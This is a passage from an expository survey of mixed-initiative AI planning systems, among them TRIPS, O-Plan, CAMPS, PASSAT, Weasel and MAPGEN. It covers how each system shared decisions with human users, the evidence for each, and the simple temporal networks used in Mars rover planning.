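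- The plan establisher is the older planner without the ability to add actions. It takes the chosen actions and works out what each one depends on and how to order them.
- The scheduler gives the actions exact times and so produces the straw plan.

Scheduling in its general form is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The scheduler used an approximation whose running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large takes about eight times as long.

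A complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists. TRIPS gave up that guarantee for speed and flexibility. Ferguson and Allen argue that the guarantee would have been of little use, because users cannot fully specify their goals in any reasonably complex problem. Even if they could, a planner would be unlikely to finish in a reasonable time, and could at best offer an approximate solution for the user to help refine.

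Allen and Ferguson did require the planner to be able to represent, check and extend a correct plan when someone gave it one. A user could say "first, fly them to High Pass Junction" and then continue the journey by truck, even if the planner would never have found that combination. The user's knowledge could thus make up for the missing guarantee.

This seems a reasonable trade-off for a planner that always has a person beside it, but it makes failures harder to understand. When a complete planner finds no plan, the user knows that none exists within its model, but a TRIPS user could not draw that conclusion. In the 1997 session, TRIPS replied "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" to a request to send truck two along the coast because the speech recogniser had inserted a word. The same request worked when the user repeated it. The user could not tell from the reply whether the route was impossible,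 a recipe was missing or a word had been misheard.

### Why the rest of the plan should stay still

Allen and Ferguson also required plan stability, which extended the minimal perturbation policy of TRAINS-95 from single routes to whole plans. A planner that finds a new optimal plan after every remark might reassign all the vehicles because the user asked about one. They expected this to confuse and frustrate people. They also thought people should be able to work on a small part of a plan, make a few decisions and then move to another part, and such wholesale changes would disrupt that.

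To keep the plan stable, the planner tried three strategies in order. For example, truck two might be bringing people from Calypso while truck one is heading to Barnacle, when the user asks for truck one to collect the people at Abyss as well.

1. The planner first keeps every existing action, together with the order of the actions and the assumptions behind them, and tries to fit the new actions around them. Here it might add Abyss after Barnacle.
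2. If that fails, it keeps everything outside the task that the user is discussing but reworks that task. Truck one might now visit Abyss before Barnacle, while truck two's journey stays the same.
3. If that fails too, it replans everything, and the result may differ substantially from the old plan.

In the group's experience, the first strategy was enough for the vast majority of extensions. It kept the plan most stable and was usually also the fastest, since the planner had the least to work out again. The planner handled modifications similarly, removing the unwanted actions and then adding the new ones as an extension.

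Stability also makes later edits easier to interpret, although Allen and Ferguson argue for it mainly for the user's sake. "Send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath" makes sense only if truck one is still going to Bath when the user says it. If the planner had given that journey to truck two without telling the user, the request would fail the necessary condition, and the user wouldn't know why.

But a plan built from small additions may be worse than one built all at once. Truck one may make a long detour to Abyss because the planner never tried giving the job to the helicopter. Allen and Ferguson do not report how much time this added to their evacuation plans, or whether a planner that started again in fact confused users more. The argument for stability is sensible, but it rests on experience. MAPGEN, the Mars rover planner, later used reference schedules to keep its plans stable.

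### What untrained users did, and what the group demonstrated

Allen and colleagues say that TRIPS successfully held dialogues with untrained users in several simple domains, including the island evacuation. Visitors to the 1999 demonstration could try the system with only basic guidance. Allen and Ferguson report that untrained users had "a good chance" of building a useful plan that met the goals.

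They do not say how many users there were, how often those users succeeded or how long they took. This evidence is weaker than what the group had published for TRAINS-95, even though Pacifica suited an experiment because its tasks had a clear end and its plans were easy to measure. In the one comparison they mention, users generally solved the problems no faster than they would have with another person who had the same information as TRIPS. They wanted a user and the system to do better than two people working together, and believed this was feasible within five years.

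Even the working prototype could make only certain kinds of modification, though these covered most of what users attempted, and its comparison of options was minimal. Other work was only a demonstration. In August 2000 the group showed a new version that used components from other institutions to plan emergency relief. The University of Rochester's *The Airlift Domain* reports that the group also linked TRIPS to an Air Force airlift scheduler in about three months.

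The 2001 paper acknowledges that TRIPS could take little initiative. It could start a clarification or correction but could not shift the work to a different part of the problem, and the user and program had to take strict turns. TRIPS's behaviour depended mainly on the user's last remark, so its own goals had little influence.

The group had recorded people planning responses to emergencies. In one conversation, a speaker suggested making three trips with a helicopter, and the other, without commenting on that, proposed immediately sending an ambulance elsewhere. A good partner may do this when something else is more urgent, although it would look like a mistake in a program that only answers its user. The new design therefore had a separate component that weighed the user's remarks against the program's own goals and news from outside. For example, a report of a heart attack could take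 priority over a question the user had just asked.

### Whose goal is it?

A program with goals of its own also needs a way to agree on them with the user. Blaylock, Dowding and Allen's *A Dialogue Model for Interaction with Planners, Schedulers and Executives* starts from the rule that neither party can change the shared state of the work alone. One party initiates a change, and the two can take turns adding to it until one of them completes it by accepting. Either can reject it at any point. In a sample dialogue about several Mars rovers, the user suggests sending Rover 2 to collect rocks. The system points out that Rover 4 is closer and asks whether to send it instead, and the user agrees. In the 1997 session, the system's "Alright" only confirmed that the program would do as the user had asked.

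In *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* (2006), Ferguson and Allen based a whole assistant on this kind of agreement. By 2007, when they published an extended version of the symposium paper, they had concluded that it was very difficult to build realistic plans with users without also dealing with how the user and the program would carry out those plans and learn from them. So their example comes from office work. A user says "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class", and the program has to choose among three interpretations.

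| Reading | Formal label | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| She would like this to happen | Desire | "OK" |
| She is already pursuing it on her own | Goal | "Good luck with that" |
| She proposes that they pursue it together | Joint goal | "OK, let's do that" |

The first two readings only require the program to record what it has learned about the user, but the third requires it to decide whether to commit itself. It chooses the third whenever possible, because it is an assistant. Before accepting the request, it checks whether it knows of a matching task. In a 2005 version of the model, described in Ferguson and Allen's *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, a separate task manager made the decision. Both articles discuss a user who asks for a projector at 9 a.m. and again at 5 p.m. A good assistant would check whether she wanted a second projector or had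 forgotten her first request, but the later article leaves this check to a more sophisticated version of the program.

Once the two have a joint goal, the program can take the initiative without waiting for another request. Suppose that it cannot buy the projector until it and the user agree on a budget. It goes through the following steps:

1. If they already agree on a figure, it continues with the purchase.
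2. If it has committed itself to a figure, it tells her.
3. If it would prefer a particular figure, it proposes that.
4. If it believes that she has one in mind, it checks with her.
5. Otherwise, it asks her.

In the example, the program asks, and she answers "fifteen hundred dollars". The program treats her answer as a proposal to assess. If it has information that only $1,000 is available, it should reject the figure and explain why. A user's change to a plan would also be a proposal, which the program could accept or refuse with a reason, and the program's own changes would need the user's agreement.

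This differs from Horvitz's account of when a program should speak up. Horvitz's program compares the expected value of acting, asking and waiting, whereas Ferguson and Allen's asks the user a question when its task requires an agreement that it does not yet have. Designers can make it take more or less initiative by changing how much of the knowledge required for its tasks is already available to it. A joint goal also obliges the program to tell the user when it cannot do its own part, and to try to do the user's part if it believes this is necessary.

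Ferguson and Allen say that they had implemented everything the example needed, although parts of the prototype did not yet match the newest version of the model. They report no trial with users and call evaluation an important area for further work. They preferred to measure how well a whole system helps people complete a task, because one component can make up for another's errors, and an excellent component helps little if the rest of the system cannot make use of it.

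The preference for joint goals is therefore also untested. It is a rule of thumb that does not account for the harm of taking on a purchase the user meant to handle herself. In the projector example the risk is small, because the program asks about the budget before placing the order, which gives her a chance to object. If the program already had all the information it needed for a task, it would not ask such a question.

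## Planners for military operations: O-Plan, CAMPS, PASSAT and Weasel

The TRIPS user on Pacifica planned for seven groups of people and three vehicles. An Air Force planner can face hundreds or even thousands of movement requirements at once, according to *Integrating Agent-Based Mixed-Initiative Control With An Existing Multi-Agent Planning System* (Burstein, Ferguson and Allen, 2003). Each requirement is a load of cargo or people that has to get from one airport to another within a certain period. Nobody can discuss that many journeys aloud, so people need other ways to steer the planning software. CAMPS, the Air Force's airlift scheduling system, was in daily use, while O-Plan, PASSAT and Weasel were research systems.

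### Why the military paid for planners

During the Gulf War, the US Military Airlift Command ran the largest airlift in history. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes a typical mission as a three-day round trip that visited at least seven airfields and cost $280,000. The command averaged more than 100 missions a day. By August 1991 it had flown more than 25,000 missions, carrying over 966,000 passengers and 774,000 tons of cargo. At $280,000 each, those missions would have cost about $7 billion, so a schedule that needed one per cent fewer missions would have saved about $70 million.

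The command's older software could not handle this. Davis, Dearth and colleagues, in *Configuration Management Issues in the Development of the Consolidated Air Mobility Planning*, recall that it ignored many important constraints and sometimes scheduled crew changes at air refuelling points, where the aircraft would be in flight. When the Gulf crisis began, the commander asked for part of the replacement about nine months early. The developers put that part into use in October 1990, while it was still immature, and then installed new versions about once a week.

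In a crisis, military staff are supposed to develop several possible courses of action and choose one. Tate, Drabble and Dalton write in *O-Plan* that existing planning systems usually let staff think through only one, because the process followed fixed steps. They hoped a more flexible planner would let people consider more options. The Defense Department's research agency supported O-Plan through its Planning Initiative with Rome Laboratory, and later funded PASSAT and the link between TRIPS and CAMPS.

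Real military plans are often secret, so the Initiative's researchers used a shared, invented setting with realistic data that they could demonstrate and publish. The setting included the island of Pacifica.

### O-Plan: a partial plan with a list of open issues

O-Plan, from the University of Edinburgh, treats a plan as a set of constraints on what may happen. There are three kinds, illustrated here with an evacuation of Abyss.

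| Part of the plan | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Issues that someone still has to settle | How will the people at Abyss get to Delta? |
| Plan entities | The main actions chosen so far | Take the people at Abyss to Delta by road |
| Detailed constraints | Times, resources and choices of object | The vehicle must be one of the two available |

The plan can be incomplete or even inconsistent, as long as the agenda lists what is wrong with it. A controller picks an issue and passes it to a knowledge source, a component that can make that kind of decision. The decision changes the plan and may raise further issues. For example, choosing road transport in the table settles the first issue but raises the issue of which of the two vehicles to send. Other components then work out how the decision affects times, fuel and so on, but they never make decisions themselves.

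O-Plan followed the least-commitment strategy that TRAINS-95 avoided, so its users had to make sense of a plan with many choices still open.

The user acts as one more knowledge source in this process. Pressing a button adds a request to intervene to the agenda, and when the program reaches that request, it opens a menu of things the user can inspect or decide. The program can also add questions for the user to the same agenda. In both cases, the user's decision goes through the same checks as any other component's, which keeps it from corrupting the plan.

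### Was neither side "in charge"?

Tate claims that user and system work in harmony and that neither is "in charge" as far as the architecture is concerned. The second claim is limited to the architecture, which permits very different divisions of labour. A person could make all the main decisions and leave the program to fill in the details, or the program could plan alone and occasionally ask a question. Tate himself assigns the decisions to different parties.

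| Decision | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|
| Which task to plan and which options to pursue | A person |
| Which issue to handle next | The program, using preset priorities that a person may override |
| What to add to the main plan, or relax in it | Either |
| What each decision implies for times and resources | The program |

Drabble and Tate's *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols* shows how a user worked with O-Plan in a demonstration. The task was to evacuate three cities on Pacifica with limited fuel and with vehicles that first had to come from Honolulu by cargo plane. The user began by telling O-Plan to ask which method to use for a task, which object to use in it, and which alternative to try if the current plan failed.

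For the evacuation of Abyss, the menu first offered ground or air transport, and the user chose ground. The user also asked to intervene, saw that two ground vehicles were possible, and picked one. For Barnacle the user chose air transport and let the program choose the helicopter. For Calypso the user chose ground transport again and left the vehicle to the program, which was supposed to pick the one still free. O-Plan then found two conditions it could not satisfy in the current plan. The user could have chosen an alternative but let the program choose, and O-Plan completed the plan.

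The user therefore had real influence. O-Plan also let the user rule out particular values, or try several decisions together and abandon them if they did not help. The program kept the excluded values so that it could return to them if the rest of the plan failed. But the choices on the menu came from a domain model that someone else had written, and users could not yet edit the plan as flexibly as O-Plan's designers wanted.

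Drabble and Tate report that O-Plan needed considerably fewer problem-solving cycles with the user's help than without it. This shows that good choices shorten the search, but it is weak evidence of which choices real planners would make, because the user in the demonstration followed a script.

The harder problem for users was keeping track of which plan O-Plan was working on. It searched by moving between alternative plans, and it could switch while the user was still thinking about one. Users could not tell it to stay with a particular plan. Drabble and Tate admit that users easily lost their way and that even someone with a clear aim found the planner hard to steer. In the demonstration, the user mixed road and air transport so that the vehicles would not compete, and each choice made sense only as part of that approach. If O-Plan switched to a plan with a different choice for Abyss,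 the user's next decision might no longer fit.

The Edinburgh group had seen this before with an earlier planner that helped users arrange supplies for naval ships at sea. They gave its users a "jotter" for notes about their approach. The program kept separate notes for each alternative plan and restored them when it returned to that plan. The notes reminded users which plan they were working on, but users still had little control over when the program switched plans.

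Tate's claim therefore describes the design accurately but is misleading about what the system was like to use. The architecture treated a person's decision like any other, but the program usually determined which plan was under discussion. TRIPS's designers later put much more effort into keeping the user's current plan stable. Drabble and Tate drew a similar lesson, and wanted O-Plan to separate the few options that matter to a person from the many alternatives generated during search.

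O-Plan's evacuation plans were demonstrations, but some of its ideas were used in practice. Tate and colleagues say that Optimum-AIV, a European Space Agency system, drew on O-Plan's plan representation to repair plans after failed tests, and that engineers used that system in preparing Ariane rockets.

### CAMPS and the aircraft that nobody had checked

CAMPS (Consolidated Air Mobility Planning System) refers both to a system in daily use and to prototypes that researchers hoped to add to it.

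| Program | Job | Status around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| CAMPS, earlier called ADANS | Schedule the Air Force's airlift and refuelling missions | In use since 1990 |
| CAMPS Mission Planner | Schedule flights for a set of movement requirements | Prototype, about a year from planned deployment |
| Barrel Allocator | Assign aircraft and crews to planned missions | Experimental module of CAMPS from September 2000 |
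| TRIPS with CAMPS | Let a planner use the Mission Planner by speech | Demonstration |

Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed CAMPS itself with the U.S. Air Force, whose budget documents for 2020 still list it as the primary planning and scheduling tool for air mobility. But Davis and colleagues say that some of its most capable tools were less effective than they should have been, because training had slipped and the military kept moving trained staff to other posts.

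The user gives the Mission Planner the movement requirements, the aircraft it may use and the airports where they may refuel. The program works out when each aircraft should leave its base, collect the cargo, deliver it and return home. It can do this in seconds or minutes, even though it must satisfy many constraints at once. If the user supplies too few aircraft or the wrong ones, some cargo arrives late or stays where it is. The user then changes the aircraft or airports and runs the scheduler again.

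In TRIPS the user edited a plan, whereas here the user mostly edits the problem. That seems sensible when a schedule has thousands of parts, since adding one suitable aircraft may fix many flights. But it gives the user less control over individual flights.

The Mission Planner's schedules may also rely on aircraft that will not be available. Planners often worked far ahead and assumed they would have aircraft, without checking which bases could spare any, and together they planned more missions than the Air Force could fly. An officer called the Barrelmaster matched missions with real aircraft and crews. Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN developed the Barrel Allocator to help with this. It considered each mission's priority and which aircraft were nearby and free, and could move a mission to a different base if necessary.

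When an urgent mission arrived, the Barrel Allocator could find aircraft for it while leaving most earlier assignments unchanged. This is the minimal perturbation policy again, with a stronger justification than the fear of confusing users. In *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004) point out that once crews have their assignments, changing them is disruptive, and planners must weigh that disruption against any gain in efficiency.

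If there were too few aircraft for every mission, the program could work out and compare several ways of relaxing the constraints, such as delivering a load a day late or sending an aircraft from a more distant base. In its semi-automated mode, the Barrelmaster could then choose among them. The developers considered this openness essential. Kramer and Smith (2002), in *Optimizing for Change*, argue that even an "optimal" solution is of little use if the people who must work with it cannot understand it.

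Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling* reports that tests on historical data suggested the tool could substantially reduce unproductive flying, partly by combining missions so that aircraft made fewer empty trips. It gives no figure, and tests on past data cannot show how Barrelmasters would use the tool under pressure. Deployment also took longer than the developers had planned. They first expected operational use in August 1999, and *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* (Becker and Smith, 2000) later gave a date of early 2000. The airlift module entered CAMPS in September 2000 but was still experimental.

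### Scheduling an airlift by voice

The three-month project that connected TRIPS to the Mission Planner also included a simplified version of the Barrel Allocator. Neither scheduling tool had been designed for conversation. The developers gave the Mission Planner a set of messages that triggered roughly the same actions a user could take on its screens, such as creating a scheduling problem, adding aircraft to it or running the scheduler. A new version of TRIPS's problem-solving manager translated the user's remarks into these messages.

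Burstein and colleagues published one dialogue in detail. The user opens a plan for the response to Hurricane Georges and asks what aircraft it will need. The Mission Planner estimates four C-141 transports and one larger C-5. The user asks where to get them, and TRIPS queries the Barrel Allocator and lists aircraft at three bases. The user picks two C-141s, and TRIPS answers that the plan still needs a C-5 and two more C-141s before it can schedule anything. After two more requests the list is complete, and TRIPS starts the scheduler without waiting for a command.

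Twelve requirements remain unscheduled. The user asks why one of them is unscheduled and learns that a C-5 cannot land at the airport where the cargo is waiting. The user suggests a C-17 instead, which needs less runway. TRIPS finds a C-17, adds it and reschedules, leaving only one requirement unscheduled. None of the aircraft can carry that load non-stop from Alaska to Puerto Rico. The user makes Charleston available for refuelling, and the program schedules everything.

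TRIPS took some useful initiative here by keeping count of the missing aircraft and determining when the scheduler had enough to work with. However, its count came from an estimate that proved too low, since the first schedule failed even with every aircraft on the list. The user might also have expected "instead" to replace the C-5 with the C-17. TRIPS added the C-17 to the available aircraft but apparently kept the C-5, since the next explanation still mentioned C-5s. That did no harm in this case, but it could in a plan where the user needed the C-5 for something else.

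The explanations mattered most. The Mission Planner produced them by looking for conditions in the problem that made a requirement impossible to meet. Among other things, it checked whether any aircraft could carry the load, whether the aircraft could use all the runways on the route, and whether it could cover each leg without refuelling. Each type of failure suggests a repair. For example, a user who reads "C-5s can't land there" can see that another type of aircraft might help, which would not be clear from "12 requirements could not be scheduled".

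The Mission Planner could already explain such failures, but it could not estimate how many aircraft a plan would need until the developers added that ability for the conversational system. The Air Force then considered making the estimate a requirement for the version it planned to deploy, which would not include speech. The project showed that a conversational system could be added to existing planning software fairly quickly, and that adding one could reveal functions the original software lacked.

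Burstein and colleagues say that users could often reach a solution more easily and naturally by speech than through the screens, which required tedious typing. They support this with the annotated dialogue, which does not show that speech was better. A test would have given airlift planners the same problems with both interfaces and compared the time taken, the errors and the schedules. TRAINS-95 had undergone a similar test on a much easier task.

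### PASSAT: completing a user's sketch

PASSAT (Plan-Authoring System based on Sketches, Advice, and Templates), from the research institute SRI International, starts from the user's ideas about the plan. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) say in *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates* that planning technology had rarely moved into significant real applications, and that a major reason was that it gave users little control.

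A template is a stored way of performing a task, such as a standard procedure or a plan from an earlier operation. Like a method in a hierarchical task network, it breaks the task into smaller ones and lists the conditions for its use. For each task, a PASSAT user can apply a template, enter the smaller tasks by hand, sketch a solution, or drop the task. PASSAT also keeps an agenda of tasks to expand, details to fill in, and broken constraints to deal with.

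A sketch is an outline that may leave out steps and mix broad tasks with small details. In *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches*, Myers built a prototype that first inferred the user's probable goals, then looked for complete plans that included everything in the sketch. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues later built on this work in *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*. PASSAT focused mainly on planning for special operations forces, so the following invented example is a hostage rescue.

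Suppose the task is to rescue hostages from a school. In one template, a team must reach the site, seize the building and bring everyone out. In another, a team can reach a site by flying to a landing zone and walking from there, provided the landing zone is out of range of known anti-aircraft guns. The user sketches two steps, landing at the football pitch and bringing everyone out by helicopter.

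| Stage | The plan |
|---|---|
| Sketch | Land at the football pitch. Bring everyone out by helicopter. |
| Expanded by PASSAT | Fly from a base, not yet chosen, to the football pitch. Walk to the school. Seize the school. Bring everyone out in helicopters, not yet chosen. |
| Completed with the user | Fly from the northern airfield to the football pitch. Walk to the school. One group blocks the road while another enters the building. Bring everyone out in two helicopters. |

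PASSAT gets from the first row to the second by matching the landing at the pitch to the template for reaching a site by air. That template supplies the first part of the rescue template, which also requires the team to seize the building. PASSAT therefore adds the flight, the walk and the seizure of the school. It adds only what follows from the sketch and the templates, and if several expansions are possible, the user chooses one.

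The remaining gaps go on the agenda. PASSAT lists the bases that satisfy all the constraints, and the user picks the northern airfield. The user expands "seize the school" with another template, which divides the team into two groups, and then chooses two helicopters. At any point the user could instead ask PASSAT to expand the open tasks automatically.

If the football pitch is within range of an anti-aircraft gun, no combination of templates can produce a legal plan from the sketch. Earlier work on sketching had assumed that this would not happen. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, added ways to handle two kinds of fault. The first is a condition that does not hold, such as the requirement that the landing zone be out of the gun's range. The second is an action that no template for the plan needs, such as "photograph the harbour"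 in a sketch of the rescue.

PASSAT identifies the fault and possible repairs, and the user decides what to do. The obvious repair for the gun is to choose another landing zone, and for the photograph it is to remove the action.

Users working directly on the plan can tell PASSAT to ignore a constraint if they have newer information, think the rule is too strict for the situation, or want to see what would happen. For example, an officer who has just heard that the gun is gone could keep the football pitch. Users can also add tasks that no template contains. Myers and colleagues regard templates as guidelines, because nobody can write a complete and correct set of them for this kind of work.

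This handles missing facts well and gives users more freedom than O-Plan's menus, but it also moves the risk to them. If the officer's report about the gun is wrong, PASSAT will have ignored, as instructed, the one rule that would have warned the team.

Advice lets the user influence many decisions at once. Myers and colleagues give examples such as using no more than three landing zones and keeping them all within a mile of the hostages. If the user or the automated planner chose a football pitch two miles from the school as a landing zone, PASSAT would notify the user that it broke the distance limit and add the conflict to the agenda. The user could then move the landing zone or drop the advice.

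Advice falls between a hard constraint and a preference. PASSAT enforces it during planning, but users can drop it if it gets in the way. *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) had developed the idea for automatic planners. There, advice could also restrict the planner's choice of methods for achieving a goal, as well as the finished plan. For example, a user might ask for transport by air whenever possible. In both cases, the user can state a policy once instead of correcting the same choice repeatedly.

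PASSAT's developers recognised that leaving so many decisions to people can overburden them. *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring* describes two ways of ranking the items on the agenda. The first ranks decisions higher if they would remove the need for many later ones, and the second follows the order in which people made similar decisions in earlier sessions. In the rescue example, the first method might put the choice of landing zone near the top, because the route, the base and the type of helicopter may all depend on it.

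Myers and colleagues present PASSAT as a way for users to develop plans quickly. They support this by describing what the system does, and do not compare officers who used sketches and advice with officers who used templates alone or planned by hand.

### Weasel: listing what the enemy might do

Weasel's developers did compare using the system with unaided planning. Caroline Hayes, A. D. Larson and U. Ravinder describe Weasel in the 2005 workshop volume from Ferguson and colleagues. It helped intelligence analysts list an enemy's likely courses of action so that their own side could test its plans against them. The researchers had watched analysts at work and found that even experts missed possibilities. Some struggled to keep all the constraints in mind, while others kept an assumption after the situation had changed.

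Each course of action assigns positions and roles to enemy units, which may defend, delay an attacker or wait in reserve. The positions lie along "avenues of approach", the corridors through which troops can move. An analyst enters the enemy's units, its mission and what intelligence suggests about its location. Weasel then generates every arrangement that fits this information.

Three of its rules describe habits the enemy may or may not follow, and the analyst can switch each one on or off. To see their effect, suppose the enemy has two identical defence units and one delay unit, and there are two avenues of approach. If only the choice of avenue matters, there are six possible arrangements.

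| Rules switched on | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| A delay unit is never alone on an avenue | 4 |
| The same, and a defence unit covers every avenue | 2 |
| Both of these, and a defence unit is never alone | 0 |

With all three rules on, each avenue needs a defence unit, but the delay unit can accompany only one of these units, so the other is alone. If the list is empty, one of the assumptions must be wrong. Analysts could quickly try different combinations and drag units to new positions in the results.

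Weasel also had hard rules that users could read but not change. The developers displayed these rules so that the program would not be a black box. They let people decide which assumptions to make and which results to take seriously. Weasel did not look for enemy actions that were unlikely but especially dangerous.

Eighteen people from the US Army and Air Force took part in the experiment. Five were experts, with at least six years of military experience, and 13 had less. Each worked on three scenarios: one hard, one easy, and one for which Weasel's answer had a serious gap because it left out every case in which the enemy covered all the avenues. In two of the three working methods, participants made their own list before they saw Weasel's, and in the third they saw Weasel's first. Two military evaluators scored the lists from 1 to 10 and agreed closely.

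| Comparison of scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Everyone, with Weasel and without | 0.018 |
| Less experienced participants, with Weasel and without | 0.0002 |
| Experts, with Weasel and without | 0.251 |
| Experts and less experienced participants, without Weasel | 0.001 |
| Experts and less experienced participants, with Weasel | 0.366 |

Lists made with Weasel scored higher on average, and the improvement was clearest among the less experienced participants. When participants worked without Weasel, the experts did significantly better than the others, but the experiment found no significant difference between the groups when they used it.

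The experiment included only five experts, so it could easily have missed a benefit to them. The design may also have favoured Weasel. Participants who made their own list first considered the same scenario again when they saw the program's list, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. A group that reconsidered the scenario without Weasel would have separated the two effects.

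In the flawed scenario, average scores did not fall when participants saw Weasel's incomplete list, but some participants repeated its omission. Hayes and colleagues give their number as three in one place and five in another, and say that three of the five were experts. Only one person made the same mistake when working alone.

An earlier experiment with a flight-planning program had suggested letting people explore the problem before they saw the computer's answer. The Weasel experiment was too small to show whether this remedy helps. Four of the five people who repeated Weasel's mistake had made their own lists first, but two of the three methods began that way, so about three of the five would be expected even if the order made no difference.

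Hayes and colleagues also suggest that the two programs failed in different ways. The flight planner had recommended a single route that saved fuel but took unnecessary risks, which may be more dangerous than an incomplete list. They thought Weasel could help train less experienced analysts, under supervision, but needed more development and testing before it was used in daily work.

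## MAPGEN: how the Mars rover planner handled a user's changes

MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator) helped NASA staff decide what the rovers Spirit and Opportunity would do each day on Mars. Unlike Weasel, it went into daily use, starting soon after the rovers landed in January 2004. It ran on Earth, and people had to approve each plan before a rover received its commands. *MAPGEN* (2004), a magazine article, calls it the first AI-based system to control a craft on another planet's surface, though "control" is a strong word for this role.

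### A new plan every Martian day

The rovers ran on solar power, so each one worked by day, sent its data to Earth, slept through most of the night and needed new instructions when it woke. A Martian day lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that this schedule left staff on Earth 19.5 hours to prepare the instructions. In that time, they had to study the new data, choose observations, build and approve a plan, turn it into low-level commands, check the commands and send them.

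Only about two hours of this were available for planning itself, according to Jónsson's 2009 tutorial, *Practical Planning Part I*. Real plans had up to 100 high-level requests and up to 3,500 low-level activities.

Scientists always requested more in total than a rover could do. They had only rough guidance about energy and other resources at that stage, and the mission encouraged them to ask for too much so that no capacity would go to waste. The plan also had to obey flight rules, which specify how to operate a rover and its instruments safely.

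An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to combine the requests into a plan, then presented it at an approval meeting. There, scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan and, if all went well, accepted it with minor changes. The operator therefore had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on it. Early tests showed that a plan built entirely by the program was too hard to analyse in the time available, and operators preferred to build theirs in small pieces that they could follow.

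The mission also needed people because MAPGEN's model was incomplete. Bresina and colleagues thought it infeasible to encode everything that made a plan good, such as which cuts would matter least to the scientists or how hard the plan would be to turn into commands. Jónsson adds that the calculation of power and heat worked only on a plan with every time fixed and took five minutes to run, which was too slow for a program that tries thousands of alternatives.

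### Two copies of the plan

MAPGEN joined two existing programs that represented plans differently.

| | APGEN | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | NASA Ames Research Center |
| What it stored | Each activity at one exact time | The possible times of each activity, and the constraints between activities |
| What it did | Displayed the plan, let users edit it and simulated its use of resources | Enforced constraints and searched for plans |

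JPL had used APGEN on several earlier missions, and the rover mission required MAPGEN's developers to keep it as the user interface. APGEN could highlight broken flight rules but could not repair them. According to *MAPGEN Planner*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, users normally edited the plan, asked APGEN to calculate resources and check the rules, and then removed any violations by hand.

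EUROPA added the ability to reason about constraints. It represents the start, end and other details of each activity as variables. Some variables have fixed values, for example when a camera heater must come on at 8:00 and run for 25 minutes, while others have only a range. The result is a flexible plan, which represents a family of valid schedules because it leaves exact times open within ranges.

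The two programs kept separate databases, which the software between them synchronised. If the operator dragged an activity on the APGEN screen, EUROPA worked out what else had to move. If EUROPA's search added an activity, APGEN displayed it. The operator saw only one schedule from the family, with exact times. This is probably easier to read than hundreds of overlapping ranges, but it did not show how much freedom was left in the schedule.

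Ai-Chang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture that a rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With APGEN alone, the user could schedule it for 11:00 and would learn about the mistake afterwards. With EUROPA enforcing the constraint, the user cannot drag the picture past 10:30.

APGEN had no convenient way to enter a constraint like this. The developers therefore built a separate tool, the Constraint Editor, where users could see the day's activities and add, change or delete the time constraints between them.

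### Where the constraints came from

EUROPA enforced three kinds of constraint on the timing of activities.

| Kind | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | The domain model, including flight rules about overlaps | The arm may not move while the rover is driving |
| Problem-specific constraint | The scientists, through the Constraint Editor | Two measurements of the atmosphere must be at least 30 minutes apart |
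| Expedient constraint | The program's own decisions | Finish the arm work before the drive |

Problem-specific constraints changed daily and often had a physical reason. *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) mentions a photograph that had to be taken at least two minutes after the rover placed its arm, to let the vibrations die down.

Expedient constraints arise because many rules leave a choice open. The rule about the arm forbids arm work and driving from overlapping but does not determine which comes first. EUROPA has to choose an order before it can calculate times, and then it enforces that order like any other constraint. An operator who finds that an activity will not move any further may therefore have run into a safety rule, a scientist's requirement or an arbitrary choice by the program, and can safely ignore only the last of these.

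### How the program knew which times were possible

Suppose a rover has to do 60 minutes of arm work, A, and a 90-minute drive, D. They may not overlap, and both must fit between 09:00 and 14:00. The planner has scheduled A for 09:00 and D for 10:00. This invented example is much smaller than any real plan.

EUROPA stores times like these in a simple temporal network, which Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, defined and analysed. The network consists of points in time and constraints of the form

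t_j − t_i ≤ w

This means point j comes at most w minutes after point i. A negative w turns the constraint into a minimum gap. In the example, z is 09:00, a is the start of the arm work and d is the start of the drive.

| Requirement | Constraint | Arrow in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A starts no earlier than 09:00 | z − a ≤ 0 | a to z, weight 0 |
| D starts no earlier than 09:00 | z − d ≤ 0 | d to z, weight 0 |
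| A ends by 14:00 | a − z ≤ 240 | z to a, weight 240 |
| D ends by 14:00 | d − z ≤ 210 | z to d, weight 210 |
| D starts after A has ended | a − d ≤ −60 | d to a, weight −60 |

The last column turns each constraint into an arrow from i to j with weight w. Adding the weights along a path gives another constraint that follows from them. The direct arrow from z to a allows A to start up to 240 minutes after 09:00. The path from z through d to a has weight 210 − 60 = 150, which is stricter because A must leave time for the drive. The shortest path always gives the tightest limit, so A must start by 11:30. The path from d through a to z has weight −60, so D cannot start before 10:00. A can therefore start between 09:00 and 11:30, and D between 10:00 and 12:30.

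A simple temporal network is consistent if at least one schedule satisfies all its constraints. Dechter and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work that a network is consistent exactly when its graph has no negative cycle. A negative cycle is a path that returns to its starting point with a total weight below zero.

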